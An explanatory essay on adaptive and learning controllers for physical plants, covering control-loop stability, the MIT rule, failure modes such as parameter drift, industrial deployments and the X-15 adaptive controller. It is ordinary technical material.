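# Self-optimising control of physical systems: how learning controllers become unstable, drift and resist verification

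## How a control loop works, and what changes when the controller learns

A self-optimising controller runs a physical process, measures how the process responds, and uses those measurements to change the rule it follows. A thermostat also measures and corrects, but its rule stays the same. Engineers have built self-optimising controllers for aircraft, ships and factories. The subject belongs mostly to adaptive control, a branch of control engineering that now overlaps with machine learning. These controllers are appealing because equipment ages, loads shift, and settings that suited a machine in spring may suit it badly in August. Problems arise because the learning part disturbs the process while taking data from it.

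### The control loop

In the plant room of a large building, chillers and pumps supply cold water for the air conditioning. Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, whether it is a chiller or an aircraft. A sensor measures the plant's output, which in this building is the temperature of the water leaving the chillers. The controller compares the reading with the desired value (the setpoint) and computes a command, which an actuator, such as a valve or a variable-speed pump, carries out. This repeating cycle is the control loop.

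One number is enough to show how it behaves. Let x(t) be the water's deviation from its setpoint at step t, in degrees, and u(t) the command. A simple plant obeys

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t),

where a is the share of the deviation that survives to the next step if the controller does nothing, and b is the strength with which a command moves the temperature. The simplest controller answers each deviation in proportion, u(t) = −k·x(t). The number k is its gain. Substituting gives x(t+1) = (a − b·k)·x(t), so the deviation after t steps is (a − b·k)^t times the one at the start. It dies out exactly when the absolute value of a − b·k is below 1, and the loop is then stable.

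If a = b = 1 and the water starts 4 degrees too warm, a gain of k = 0.5 halves the deviation at each step (4, 2, 1, 0.5). With k = 1, the deviation vanishes in one step. With k = 1.5, the temperature overshoots but still settles (4, −2, 1, −0.5). With k = 2, the deviation alternates between 4 and −4 forever, and with k = 2.5 it grows (4, −6, 9, −13.5). So every gain between 0 and 2 is stable, and 1 is the best. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback and Control* (2011) uses the same loop to steer a robot towards a wall, and the best gain brings the robot to the right distance in a single step.

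Suppose the reading arrives one step late because the water takes time to travel down the pipe to the sensor. The controller then acts on x(t−1), and the loop becomes x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1). The range of stable gains shrinks by half, to between 0 and 1. A gain of 1, which was ideal without the delay, now produces 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0, 4, 4 and so on indefinitely. When the water reaches its setpoint, the controller is still responding to the old reading of 4, so it drives the deviation to −4. A gain of 1.5, which was stable without the delay, now produces growing swings of 4, 4, −2, −8, −5, 7, 14.5. The best gain falls from 1 to 1/4, and even then the deviation only about halves at each step. A second step of delay lowers the stability limit further, to about 0.62.

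Substituting x(t) = z^t into the delayed loop gives z² − z + k = 0. The roots of this equation are the poles of the loop, and the loop is stable when every pole has an absolute value below 1 (or, in continuous time, a negative real part). A transfer function is the ratio of a system's output to its input, written in terms of z. The poles are the roots of its denominator. The function also gives how much the system magnifies and delays an oscillation of any frequency.

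A model can leave out other things besides delay, such as inertia. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Control* adds inertia to the motor loop with one step of delay, so that half of the motor's speed carries over from each step to the next. The largest stable gain drops from 1 to 1/2. An engineer whose model left out inertia could calculate that a gain of 0.8 was safe, install it, and watch the arm swing wider and wider. Engineers call such missing behaviour unmodelled dynamics. Testing can reveal the mistake if the gain is fixed, but a controller that adjusts its own gain may pass the test at 0.3 and reach 0.8 in service.

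### The learning loop

Letting the gain change is useful when b is unknown. The controller stores an estimate of b and sets k to 1 divided by that estimate. With a = 1, this would bring the water to its setpoint in one step if the estimate were right. Suppose the estimate is 0.4 and the true value is 1. The gain is then 2.5, and a frozen controller (one whose parameters no longer change) would diverge as above. A learning controller starts with the same gain, so it commands −10 and the water goes from 4 to −6. Because a command of −10 changed the temperature by −10, the controller can calculate that b is 1. It corrects its estimate, the gain becomes 1, and the next step brings the water to its setpoint.

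That example assumes the best conditions for learning, with no noise, no delay and the right form of model. Once the water is at its setpoint, the command and the change are both zero, so the same calculation divides zero by zero and gives no estimate. Learning needs signals that keep varying enough to determine every parameter, a condition called persistent excitation. If the plant responds one step later than the model assumes, the controller attributes a change caused by the previous command to the current one.

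In *Adaptive Control*, Bernhardsson and Åström draw the arrangement as a regular feedback loop with a second loop around it that adjusts the controller's parameters. The second loop is the learning loop, and the speed at which it changes the parameters is the adaptation rate. In the example, the plant now follows x(t+1) = (a − b·k(t))·x(t), where the gain k(t) depends on earlier values of the temperature x. Because the gain depends on past temperatures and multiplies the current one, the system is no longer linear. The pole test assumes that k is fixed, so it can no longer establish whether the system is stable.

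An ideal learning controller would balance two uses of every command, steering the plant and probing it for information. The Soviet theorist Feldbaum described this in 1960 as dual control. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, doing both at once makes the problem so strongly nonlinear that most of the field pursued stability first, then accurate parameters, and optimal performance last. This order matters for anything sold as "self-optimising" because the classical guarantees mostly concern stability rather than optimal performance.

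The control theorist Brian Anderson (2005) distinguishes three time scales in an adaptive system: that of the control loop, that of identification (working out the plant's parameters from data), and that on which the plant itself changes. In a cooling plant, the loop might act every minute, identification might need several days of records, and the chillers might lose efficiency over a season as deposits build up in their tubes. The water temperature then settles before the gain changes noticeably, and the estimates become accurate before the plant changes much. Engineers call the gap between the control loop and the learning loop time-scale separation. The drawback is that the controller adapts slowly to sudden changes. If a pump loses half its capacity in one afternoon, an estimator that needs days of data will be wrong for days, and speeding it up brings the learning loop closer to the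 speed of the control loop. There may be no adaptation rate that is fast enough to track such changes and slow enough to keep the loops separate.

Engineers largely built self-adjusting controllers first and analysed them later. A French engineer, Maurice LeBlanc, proposed a self-adjusting scheme for electric railways in 1922, but the main push came from autopilots in the 1950s, because constant gains would limit a fast aircraft to a small part of its range of flight conditions. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues added an adjusting loop around a standard feedback loop, using a form of gradient descent that became known as the MIT rule. Bernhardsson and Åström call these years "the brave period", when people had an idea, built a system and flew it. *Regret Analysis* (2025) recounts that an experimental X-15 aircraft crashed in 1967 with an "adaptive" controller of this heuristic kind on board.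 Stability theory followed in the 1970s, and work on robustness to disturbances and unmodelled dynamics in the 1980s. Reinforcement learning took shape as a field at the end of that decade.

### What people call self-optimising

Not every controller described as self-optimising, or by a similar name, contains a learning loop. A controller that is tuned automatically on demand has no learning loop once the tuning has finished. Gain scheduling doesn't have one either. The controller measures a variable, such as airspeed, that tracks the plant's condition, and looks up gains that an engineer worked out beforehand.

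In model-reference adaptive control, the designer specifies a reference model, a small simulated system that responds to commands the way the real one should. The controller adjusts its parameters using the gap between the plant's output and the model's output. Bernhardsson and Åström use a plant that obeys dy/dt = −y + 0.5u and want it to behave like dy/dt = −2y + 2r, where r is the command signal. The controller is u = θ₁r − θ₂y. Substitution shows that θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 2 give a perfect match, but the adaptive law has to produce that behaviour without being given the plant's coefficients. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, simulate a harder case, in which the plant's damping drops by a factor of a hundred midway through the run. The controller changes its parameters rapidly and the output continues to follow the reference. The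 method assumes that matching parameters exist. It aims to bring the tracking error to zero while keeping all signals bounded, and the parameters need not converge to the true ones.

Self-tuning regulators set their gains less directly. The controller estimates a model of the plant, typically by least squares updated at every step, and then computes its gains as if the estimate were exact. This shortcut is called certainty equivalence. The chilled-water example above was a simple self-tuning regulator. These regulators can work surprisingly well with a bad model. Bernhardsson and Åström apply one to a plant whose response to commands is three times that of the model and whose noise also has a different structure. If the regulator's parameters settle and the signals stay bounded, it still converges to the controller with the smallest possible output variance, so good control is weak evidence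 that the model is correct.

Extremum seeking needs no model of the plant. The controller adds a small regular wobble to a setting and checks whether performance rises and falls in step with it. Suppose a cooling plant draws 100 + (s − 30)² kilowatts at fan speed s. The controller does not have this formula and runs the fan at 35 + sin(ωt). The power then contains a term 10·sin(ωt). Multiplying the measured power by sin(ωt) and averaging over a full cycle gives 5, and the positive sign means that the fan should slow down. At a speed of 25 the result would be −5, and at the optimum of 30 it is zero. Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, dates the first rigorous stability proof to 2000, almost eighty years after LeBlanc. Under the proof's assumptions, the system converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum, and the designer can make that neighbourhood as small as desired through the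 choice of wobble. The proof requires the optimisation to be slow compared with the plant. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) treats the wobble as a third time scale, slower than the plant but faster than the optimisation.

In reinforcement learning, which comes from computer science, the designer specifies a reward and an algorithm searches for a policy, a rule from measurements to commands, that collects as much reward as possible over time. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports live trials on two commercial cooling systems. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the reward was minus the energy that the chiller plant used over a five-minute step. Vernade and colleagues attribute the difference between reinforcement learning and adaptive control to the settings in which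 the fields developed. Reinforcement learning developed mainly in simulators, where millions of trials are possible and a crash does no damage, while control engineers worked on physical plants and came to treat optimality as secondary to stability. A controller described as reinforcement learning may not learn in service. If engineers train a policy in simulation and freeze it before installing it, the installed controller has no learning loop.

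The narrowest use of "self-optimising control" is that of the chemical engineer Sigurd Skogestad, and it involves no learning while the plant runs. In *Self-optimizing control*, Skogestad (2000) asks which variables a plant should hold constant. He defines loss as the difference between the actual operating cost and the lowest possible cost, and calls control self-optimizing when constant setpoints keep that loss acceptable despite disturbances. He gives the example of a cook who holds the oven at the temperature in the recipe and gets a cake close to its best without solving an optimisation problem. The choice of variable can matter a great deal. He calculates the loss for a column that separates propane from propylene when the feed becomes richer in the lighter component. Holding the ratio of top product to feed constant loses $2.53 a minute. Holding the ratio of reflux (the liquid returned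 to the top of the column) to feed constant loses less than a cent. A frozen controller can do this, and a learning loop has less to add where the frozen controller does it well enough.

### Five ways in which the learning goes wrong

The cooling plant can illustrate all five failures. We assume that its controller uses its own records to adjust itself and is designed to minimise electricity use.

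- *Instability*: the learning loop changes the gain about as fast as the water temperature responds, and the two loops drive each other into growing swings.
- *Parameter drift*: during weeks of mild weather the readings barely vary, and sensor noise slowly moves the parameters to values that the data do not justify. A sudden oscillation after such a quiet spell is called bursting.
- *A wrong model that fits its own data*: the controller has always opened the valve in fixed proportion to the temperature, so its records cannot separate the effect of the valve from that of the temperature, and several incompatible models of the plant fit them equally well.
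- *A retraining loop*: every month engineers retrain the model that forecasts cooling demand on data from a building that the previous model was already pre-cooling at night, so each model learns from conditions that its predecessor created.
- *Objective drift*: the controller goes on cutting the electricity on the meter, while the gap widens between that figure and what the owners want, which is a comfortable building and chillers that last.

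## Which controllers in use today learn while they run

Few of the controllers that companies now advertise as adaptive or autonomous seem to change themselves once they are running a plant. Most learned in a simulator, and engineers then installed the result. The claims are hard to compare because "learning" can mean at least four arrangements, which differ in what changes after commissioning (the point at which engineers hand a working system over to routine use):

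- *Frozen*: engineers train the controller and install it, and its parameters stay the same until someone replaces it.
- *Versioned*: engineers retrain the controller in batches on newer data, and each release is a new frozen controller.
- *Continuously updated*: the controller changes its own parameters while it runs the plant, as a self-tuning regulator does at every step.
- *Memory-based*: the weights (the parameters of a neural network) stay fixed, but stored measurements, notes or recent context change how the controller behaves.

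### Whether memory counts as learning

A memory-based controller can learn while it runs, even though its weights stay fixed after training. The chilled-water controller in the previous section is a textbook adaptive controller, and it corrected its stored estimate of b, and with it its gain, after a single step. Its program never changed, so anyone who inspected only the code would call it frozen. Whether an engineer classes the stored number as a parameter or as memory makes no difference to whether the controller learns.

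If any use of memory counted as learning, almost every controller in industry would be a learning one. The most common type, the PID controller, responds to the present deviation, the accumulated sum of past deviations and the rate of change. Take the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d, where x is the deviation of the water temperature from its setpoint and d is a constant heat leak of unknown size. The controller keeps a running sum s, to which it adds 6% of each deviation, and commands u(t) = −0.5·x(t) − s(t). The water settles at its setpoint with s equal to d, so in a sense the controller has learned the size of the leak. But its immediate response to a further deviation of one degree is exactly as strong as on the first day. The poles of the loop are 0.7 and 0.8 whatever the size of the leak, and an engineer can calculate them before switching the plant on.

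A better test for learning is whether the controller uses the plant's past responses to change its gain. The self-tuning regulator passes this test. The PID controller fails it, and so does gain scheduling, which sets the gain from a present reading alone. The test is also useful in practice because the pole calculation fails when the gain changes.

Legged robots are harder to classify. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained two neural networks entirely in simulation and ran them on a four-legged robot without further training. One network uses the robot's recent movements and commands to summarise its conditions, such as the load it carries or how slippery the floor is, and updates the summary ten times a second. The other uses that summary to choose joint commands a hundred times a second. The robot therefore reacts differently to the same stumble on a slippery floor, although no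 network weight has changed. Recurrent policies, which are networks that pass an internal state from each step to the next, can do the same with a longer memory. By the gain test, both RMA and recurrent policies are learning in the loop.

A controller with fixed weights and a changing memory still learns while it runs, but it can be easier to test than one whose weights keep changing. Training has already fixed every behaviour that the memory can select, so engineers could in principle test the whole range before installation, particularly if the memory clears at each restart. An open-ended weight update could lead to behaviour outside any tested range. A self-tuning regulator with one bounded estimate is also easier to test for this reason, and it is still considered a learning controller.

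Language-model agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps) pass the test more clearly if they keep notes and act on them. Suppose such an agent supervises a cooling plant and writes, "The west chiller overshoots, so change its setpoint by half as much." From the next day, it responds half as strongly to a given error until someone deletes the note. A note can contain any text, so no one can test every possible note in advance. Operators can at least read a note, unlike a neural network's weights. If a person approves every note before the agent uses it, the system is closer to a versioned controller. An agent that writes a log but never consults it isn't learning.

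### Yokogawa's agents in chemical and gas plants

In 2018, the Japanese industrial control company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a reinforcement learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Takamitsu Matsubara of the institute says it can produce a robust policy in a limited number of learning trials. Instrumentation.co.za's *AI takes control of chemical plant for 35 days* (2022) reports that the developers tried FKDPP on a training rig in 2019 and on a simulator of an entire plant in 2020, and that in early 2022 it ran a distillation column for 35 days at a chemical plant belonging to the Japanese company JSR.

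Experienced operators had been setting this column's valves by hand because ordinary automation controlled it poorly. The controller had to hold the liquid at the right level and keep the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible, and sudden rain or snow could upset the balance. After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and ran for almost a year in total. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials, the plant's new owner, had formally adopted the system.

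Both companies say that the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and they offer this as proof of robustness. It is also the best public evidence that the controller is frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed in service, since a controller that had relearned the modified plant would no longer be the same model. Yokogawa's other products also suggest this. Customers of its *AI Control Learning Service* build a simulator, and the learning takes place there. Yokogawa (2023) describes a companion service in which customers create a model and then install it on an edge controller, a small industrial computer beside the equipment. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because Yokogawa does not state outright that the parameters stay fixed.

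Yokogawa and its customer report that the controller cut the column's steam use by 40% compared with operators maintaining the liquid level by hand. A large part of the saving may come from automating a manual job. The controller does not seem to have learned while in service, so the result does not show whether such learning helps.

The larger deployment is at Fadhili, a gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Several FKDPP agents there control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas with a solution of amines, which steam then regenerates. Yokogawa (2025) reports that it trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them and introduced them in three phases. It then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that the existing safety functions still applied. The initial results are a 10% to 15% reduction in amine and steam use and a reduction of about 5% in power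 use. These are the vendor's figures, published while a detailed evaluation was still under way. Control Global's undated article *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* repeats them and also reports that the evaluation was still in progress.

Descriptions of the AI agents at Fadhili vary in how much adaptability they claim. Engineer Live's *AI agency* says the agents can "adapt to scenarios not explicitly included during training". Yokogawa makes a narrower claim in a footnote, which defines autonomous control AI as robust enough to handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not encountered before. A frozen policy can meet that definition. The chilled-water controller with a fixed gain of 1 does so in a small way, since it stays stable for any b between 0 and 2 without learning.

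In November 2026, AI functions became a standard part of CENTUM, Yokogawa's main control system, with the release announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an "AI control block" in the plant's own controller computes commands from a model that FKDPP has produced, and operators watch it as they would watch a PID loop. This source is a machine-written news summary and so weak on details, but its description again suggests that the model is finished before it goes into use.

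Systems that use the same algorithm can differ in how much they adapt. At a craft brewery in Kyoto Prefecture, FKDPP ran outside the control loop. It produced a temperature schedule in a simulation of the fermentation, and the brewmaster reviewed the schedule and set the temperatures by hand. Control Global reports that fermentation time fell from 336 hours to 240.

### Fusion experiments

A tokamak holds plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, in a ring-shaped magnetic field. The plasma moves too fast for a person to steer, which makes tokamaks attractive for learned control. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in simulation and used it on TCV, a Swiss tokamak. The policy commanded 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, and its weights stayed fixed during the experiments.

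Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, used the same method at DIII-D, a machine in San Diego nearly twice the size of TCV. Its chief executive, Aleksei Zolotarev, told NS Energy that the agent ran millions of experiments in a digital replica before the team transferred it to the real machine. The replica runs more slowly than the plasma it imitates, so the agent could not have kept training in it during a discharge (one run of the machine). Zolotarev mentions machine learning's "adaptive strategies", but he attributes the agent's robustness to the instabilities and deviations that the team included in training. The company says the agent kept the plasma stable through several of nine successful discharges and held the plasma's position through a change between two modes of confinement. Zolotarev declined to claim an improvement over existing control before peer review. He says the company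 refines its tools against experimental data, but not whether the team retrained the agent between discharges, which would make it a versioned controller.

In 2026, Princeton researchers let an AI system adjust six heating systems at once. Chip.pl, citing the journal *Nuclear Fusion*, reports that it made a decision every 20 milliseconds. In one experiment it recognised the signs of a tearing mode, an instability that can disrupt the plasma, about 200 milliseconds ahead. That was enough time for around ten decisions, and the system prevented the instability by changing the plasma's parameters. A network with fixed parameters could do all of this, and Chip.pl's account does not make clear whether any of the controller's own parameters changed during the experiment. One avoided instability is also not enough to establish a success rate, which would require knowing how often the system missed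 a warning or reacted to a false one.

### Evonik's models and Google's cooling

Evonik's chemicals business in Marl and Antwerp uses models that combine machine learning with equations for heat and chemical reactions, and that draw on more than a million simulations run beforehand. Chemical Processing reports that the models recommend operating conditions within seconds, and that operators review the recommendations before they adjust anything. Evonik's goal is a "self-optimizing" production network, and it is still developing automatic transfer of the results to plant control systems. Even then, the models would learn while running only if Evonik also began to update them from the plant's data.

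Measured daily steam use in a distillation process was 6% lower on average after a dashboard based on the models came into use in late 2024. Evonik's own researchers published this result in a journal in October 2026, which makes it easier to check than a press release. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, part of the difference could be due to different feedstock or to operators paying closer attention to steam once they had a dashboard.

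Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known candidate for versioned learning, although its published results are old. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a system that picked new cooling settings every five minutes. The system checked each setting against the operators' safety constraints, and the local control system checked it again. Operators could switch from AI control to the site's ordinary rules at any time. DeepMind, the Google AI laboratory that developed the system, reported that energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% some months later, which it attributed to more data. That implies retraining in service, but DeepMind did not describe how anyone approved a new model. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Jerry Luo and colleagues, reports savings of about 9% and 13%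 in later trials on two commercial cooling systems. All of these figures are the developers' own measurements.

### Drones, engines and robots

Some controllers clearly do update continuously, and they tend to change only a few numbers. *Neural-Fly enables rapid learning for agile flight in strong winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained on 12 minutes of flight data to represent how wind pushes a drone. The network stays fixed in flight, while the drone continuously uses its tracking errors to update a small set of coefficients that determine how the network's outputs combine into a predicted force. In a wind tunnel, the drone followed its path more accurately than it did with the other controllers the researchers tried, in winds up to about twice as strong as those in the training data. The updates happen too fast for anyone to approve each one, so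 engineers approve the update rule instead.

The most common controllers that learn while they run are probably in petrol cars. An engine computer uses the oxygen sensor in the exhaust to learn corrections to how much fuel it injects, and it keeps the long-term corrections after the driver switches off. Each correction multiplies the fuel command, so it changes a gain. If the corrections reach a preset limit, the computer stores a fault and turns on a warning light. Engine computers are not marketed as AI, but they fit the definition of a learning controller better than most systems that are. The adaptive controller of the X-15 also changed its gains in flight, with much worse results.

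Robots that run large neural networks are further from continuous updating, partly because of limited memory. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenVLA, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. OpenVLA needs roughly 14 gigabytes of memory just to run, which approaches or exceeds what some onboard computers can spare. Training usually takes several times as much memory as running, so such a robot is more likely to send its data away for retraining and receive a new version of the model.

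### Language models as plant supervisors

A language model is too slow for most control loops, but it could change their setpoints every few minutes or hours. Grover and colleagues describe a similar division in robots, where a large model does the slow reasoning and a small policy handles the fast control. Using language models this way in process plants is still mostly a plan. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a solutions architect at Yokogawa, told Control Global that users can now get recommendations from generative AI, "though not yet for closed-loop control".

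Companies announced two industrial AI projects in October 2026. Chemical Processing reports that Honeywell plans an AI platform at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria to identify production constraints and support operators' decisions. Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise plan AI agents for control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy optimisation. Neither announcement includes a measured result. If these agents record how the plant behaved and consult those records later, they will be memory-based learners, even if a person still carries out every change.

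Companies disclose savings much more readily than who approves a new model or what happens when it fails. The table marks where this information is missing and where a classification is inferred. None of the industrial savings figures in the table was independently measured, and none is based on comparing a controller that kept learning with a frozen copy of itself.

| System | Degree of adaptation | What changes after commissioning, and how often | Who approves changes | Fallback | Result |
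|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokogawa at ENEOS Materials | Frozen, by inference | Apparently nothing, even after plant modifications | Not stated | Not stated | 40% less steam than manual control (vendor and customer) |
| Yokogawa at Fadhili | Probably frozen | Not stated | Not stated | The plant's existing safety functions | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power (vendor, initial) |
| Next Step Fusion at DIII-D | Frozen during a discharge, by inference | Possible refinement between discharges | Not stated | Not stated | Nine successful discharges, no claim of improvement (company) |
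| Princeton plasma control | Unsettled | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | One instability avoided after a warning of about 200 ms (researchers) |
| Evonik process models | Probably frozen, advisory | Not stated | Operators review each recommendation | Operators run the plant as before | 6% less steam a day (company researchers) |
| Google data-centre cooling | Versioned, by inference | The model, at intervals not stated | Not stated for models; two automatic checks on each command | The site's ordinary control rules | About 30% energy savings in 2018 (developer) |
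| Neural-Fly drone | Continuously updated | A few coefficients, throughout the flight | No one approves individual updates | Not stated | Smaller tracking errors in a wind tunnel (researchers) |
| Language-model supervisors | Memory-based if they act on their own notes | Notes, at any time | Operators, where the model only advises | The existing control system | None announced |

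## Instability when learning is as fast as the physical process

A learning controller can become unstable even if every gain it passes through would be stable when held constant. The MIT rule of 1958 is the easiest example, because a few lines of algebra give the exact adaptation rate at which it becomes unstable.

### The MIT rule and its stability limit

Suppose engineers know how quickly a plant responds but not how strongly. Its output y obeys

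y″ + a·y′ + b·y = kp·u,

where u is the controller's command to the plant, each prime mark stands for one differentiation with respect to time, and a and b are known and positive. The strength kp is positive but unknown. Written as a transfer function, the plant is kp/(s² + as + b), with s in the role that z plays for a loop that moves in steps. The reference model has the same form, a known strength km and an output ym. The controller multiplies the operator's command r by a gain k, so u = k·r, and the plant matches the model when k = km/kp.

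With k frozen, this arrangement is always stable, because the controller doesn't react to the output and the plant settles by itself. Any instability has to come from the learning loop.

That loop measures the error e = y − ym and moves k downhill on e²/2, which is gradient descent on the squared error. The slope is e times the amount by which e changes per unit of k. For a fixed k, that amount is the plant's response to the raw command, which equals (kp/km)·ym. Nobody knows kp/km, but it is a positive constant, so the designer can fold it into the adaptation rate g. Scaling ym by b as well keeps the algebra short, and the rule becomes

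dk/dt = −g·(b·ym)·e.

Now hold the command at a constant value R. The model's output settles at km·R/b, so b·ym equals km·R. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives

e″ + a·e′ + b·e = (kp·k − km)·R.

Differentiating this once, putting −g·km·R·e in place of dk/dt and looking for solutions proportional to exp(st) gives the characteristic equation of the whole system:

s³ + a·s² + b·s + g·km·kp·R² = 0.

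Its roots are the poles. When all the coefficients of such a cubic are positive, every root has a negative real part exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one (the Routh–Hurwitz test). The loop is therefore stable when

g·km·kp·R² < a·b.

A designer who leaves out the scaling by b gets limits on g that are b times larger, and nothing else changes.

With a = 2, b = 4 and km = kp = 1, the condition becomes g·R² < 8, so g must stay below 8 when the command is 1 and below 2 when the command is 2. Suppose the engineers choose g = 4 and test with a command of 1. The error oscillates, but each cycle is only about 28% as large as the one before, and the system passes. If someone then doubles the command in service, with the same plant and software, each cycle is about 2.5 times as large as the one before.

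Dividing the condition by b turns it into a comparison of two rates. The left side, g·km·kp·R²/b, is the rate at which k would approach its correct value if the plant settled instantly. The right side, a, is twice the rate at which the plant's oscillations die away. So in this example the learning loop can be up to twice as fast as the plant before the system fails. Exactly at the limit, the cubic factors into (s + a)(s² + b), and the error oscillates forever at the plant's natural frequency.

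The designer can fix the dependence on R by dividing the update by (b·ym)² plus a small constant. In this example, any g below 8 is then safe whatever the size of the command, but still only if the command stays constant.

### Varying commands and wrong models

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, defends the practitioners who distrust adaptive control, partly by citing the unpredictable failures of the MIT rule. Besides the limit above, he describes a resonance that appears when the command is a sine wave, and a failure caused by the wrong model.

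A simpler plant, kp/(s + 1), shows how the resonance arises. Under a constant command, its characteristic equation is a quadratic with positive coefficients, so the MIT rule is stable at every adaptation rate. If the command instead oscillates at one radian per second, an error in k enters the plant multiplied by the present command, but the rule weights its correction by the model's output, which lags the command by 45 degrees. The command and the model's output therefore have opposite signs for a quarter of every cycle, during which a fast learning loop can correct k in the wrong direction. The strength of the correction also rises and falls twice per cycle. If the frequency of this variation has the right relation to the frequency at which the plant and the learning loop oscillate together, the oscillation grows with each cycle. An adaptation rate that is safe at one command frequency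 may therefore be unsafe at another, and tests with constant commands would not reveal this.

A wrong model can be worse, because slowing the learning doesn't help. Suppose the real plant matches the model except that it responds half a second later, and again let km = kp = 1, so that the gain ought to be 1. With a command that repeats every four seconds, the delay puts the plant 45 degrees behind the model. The MIT rule stops adjusting k when the product of e and ym averages zero, which happens here at k = 1.41, but the mean squared error is smallest at k = 0.71. At k = 1.41 the mean squared error is the same as with the controller switched off (k = 0).

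With a command that repeats every second, the plant moves in the opposite direction to the model. When the controller raises k, the error grows, and the rule raises k further. Halving g doubles the time this takes but doesn't prevent it. Slow convergence becomes slow divergence when the plant falls a quarter of a cycle behind the model, and unmodelled dynamics usually add more lag as the frequency rises. Every positive adaptation rate therefore fails at high frequencies, which is why Anderson finds them so dangerous. Rohrs's well-known counterexample to adaptive control also depends on dynamics that the model leaves out.

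### Why slow learning usually helps

Engineers analyse slow learning with averaging theory. If g is small, k hardly changes during one cycle of the command. They can therefore treat k as fixed, work out how the plant behaves once it has settled, and average the update over a cycle. This gives an equation for k alone. By the main theorem, if this averaged equation has a resting point that nearby solutions approach exponentially, then for small enough g the real k stays close to the averaged one.

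For the plant with a = 2 and b = 4 under a constant command, the averaged equation is

dk/dt = −(g·km·kp·R²/b)·(k − km/kp).

With g = 0.1 and R = 1, the averaged equation predicts that the error in k shrinks with a time constant of 40 seconds (the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value). The plant's own oscillations have a time constant of one second. The exact cubic gives 39.5 seconds, so the approximation is very good. With g = 8, the real system oscillates forever, although the averaged equation predicts that the error shrinks with a time constant of half a second.

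Time-scale separation therefore splits one hard question into two easier ones. The first is whether the control loop is stable at each gain that k passes through, with that gain frozen. The second is whether the averaged equation leads k to a good value. The pole test answers the first, since a gain that changes slowly enough behaves almost like a fixed one, but both answers must be yes. With the half-second delay and the one-second command, the averaged equation diverges, and averaging theory correctly predicts that slow learning will fail. The theorem is also of limited practical help because it often doesn't give engineers a usable number for "small enough".

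### Faults that need a fast response

Slow learning may adapt the controller too late after sudden damage, as with the pump that lost half its capacity in an afternoon. Suppose a fault removes 80% of the plant's response, so kp falls from 1 to 0.2. The correct k rises from 1 to 5. Learning also becomes five times slower, because its speed is proportional to kp. At g = 0.1, the time constant grows from 40 seconds to 200, and removing 95% of the error takes ten minutes. Raising g to 20 would cut that to a few seconds on the damaged plant, where the stability limit on g is 40. On the healthy plant the limit is 8, so the same controller would have gone unstable before the fault.

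Designers who use Lyapunov's method reply that the fault lies with the MIT rule and that fast learning can be stable. They begin with a quantity V that measures the total error, and choose the update so that V can never grow. For the plant kp/(s + 1), let x = k − km/kp be the error in the gain. The output error then obeys

e′ = −e + kp·x·r.

The update rule dk/dt = −g·r·e differs from the MIT rule only in using the command r instead of the model's output, so the correction no longer lags. With this rule, the two terms containing x cancel in the derivative of V = e²/2 + kp·x²/(2g), leaving dV/dt = −e². V therefore never increases, for any command and any positive g.

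The limit of 8 also disappears for the second-order plant if the update uses e + e′ instead of e, but this requires one more measurement.

The reply is mathematically correct, but the proof covers only the dynamics in the model. Suppose the plant kp/(s + 1) has an actuator that lags by a tenth of a second, which the designer left out of the model. The characteristic equation gains an extra term, and stability under a constant command now requires g·kp·R² to stay below 11. This limit again depends on the square of the command, and the designer cannot calculate it without knowing about the lag. Lyapunov-based designs can learn as fast as the plant moves when the model is accurate at that speed, but sudden damage may well change more than the one number that the controller was built to learn.

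### How the X-15-3 set its gain

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew at up to Mach 6.7. Three were built, and only the X-15-3 had the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell. The X-15-3 broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

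The MH-96 set its gain by looking for the edge of instability, rather than by using the MIT rule or estimating a model of the aircraft. Control surfaces are much more effective in thick air than in thin air, so the controller needed a higher gain at high altitude than at low altitude. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised its gain until the loop just began to oscillate, a value the engineers called the critical gain, and then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. A filter passed only signals near the expected oscillation frequency, and a circuit compared their strength with a fixed threshold. The system lowered the gain when the signals were stronger than the threshold and raised it when they were weaker.

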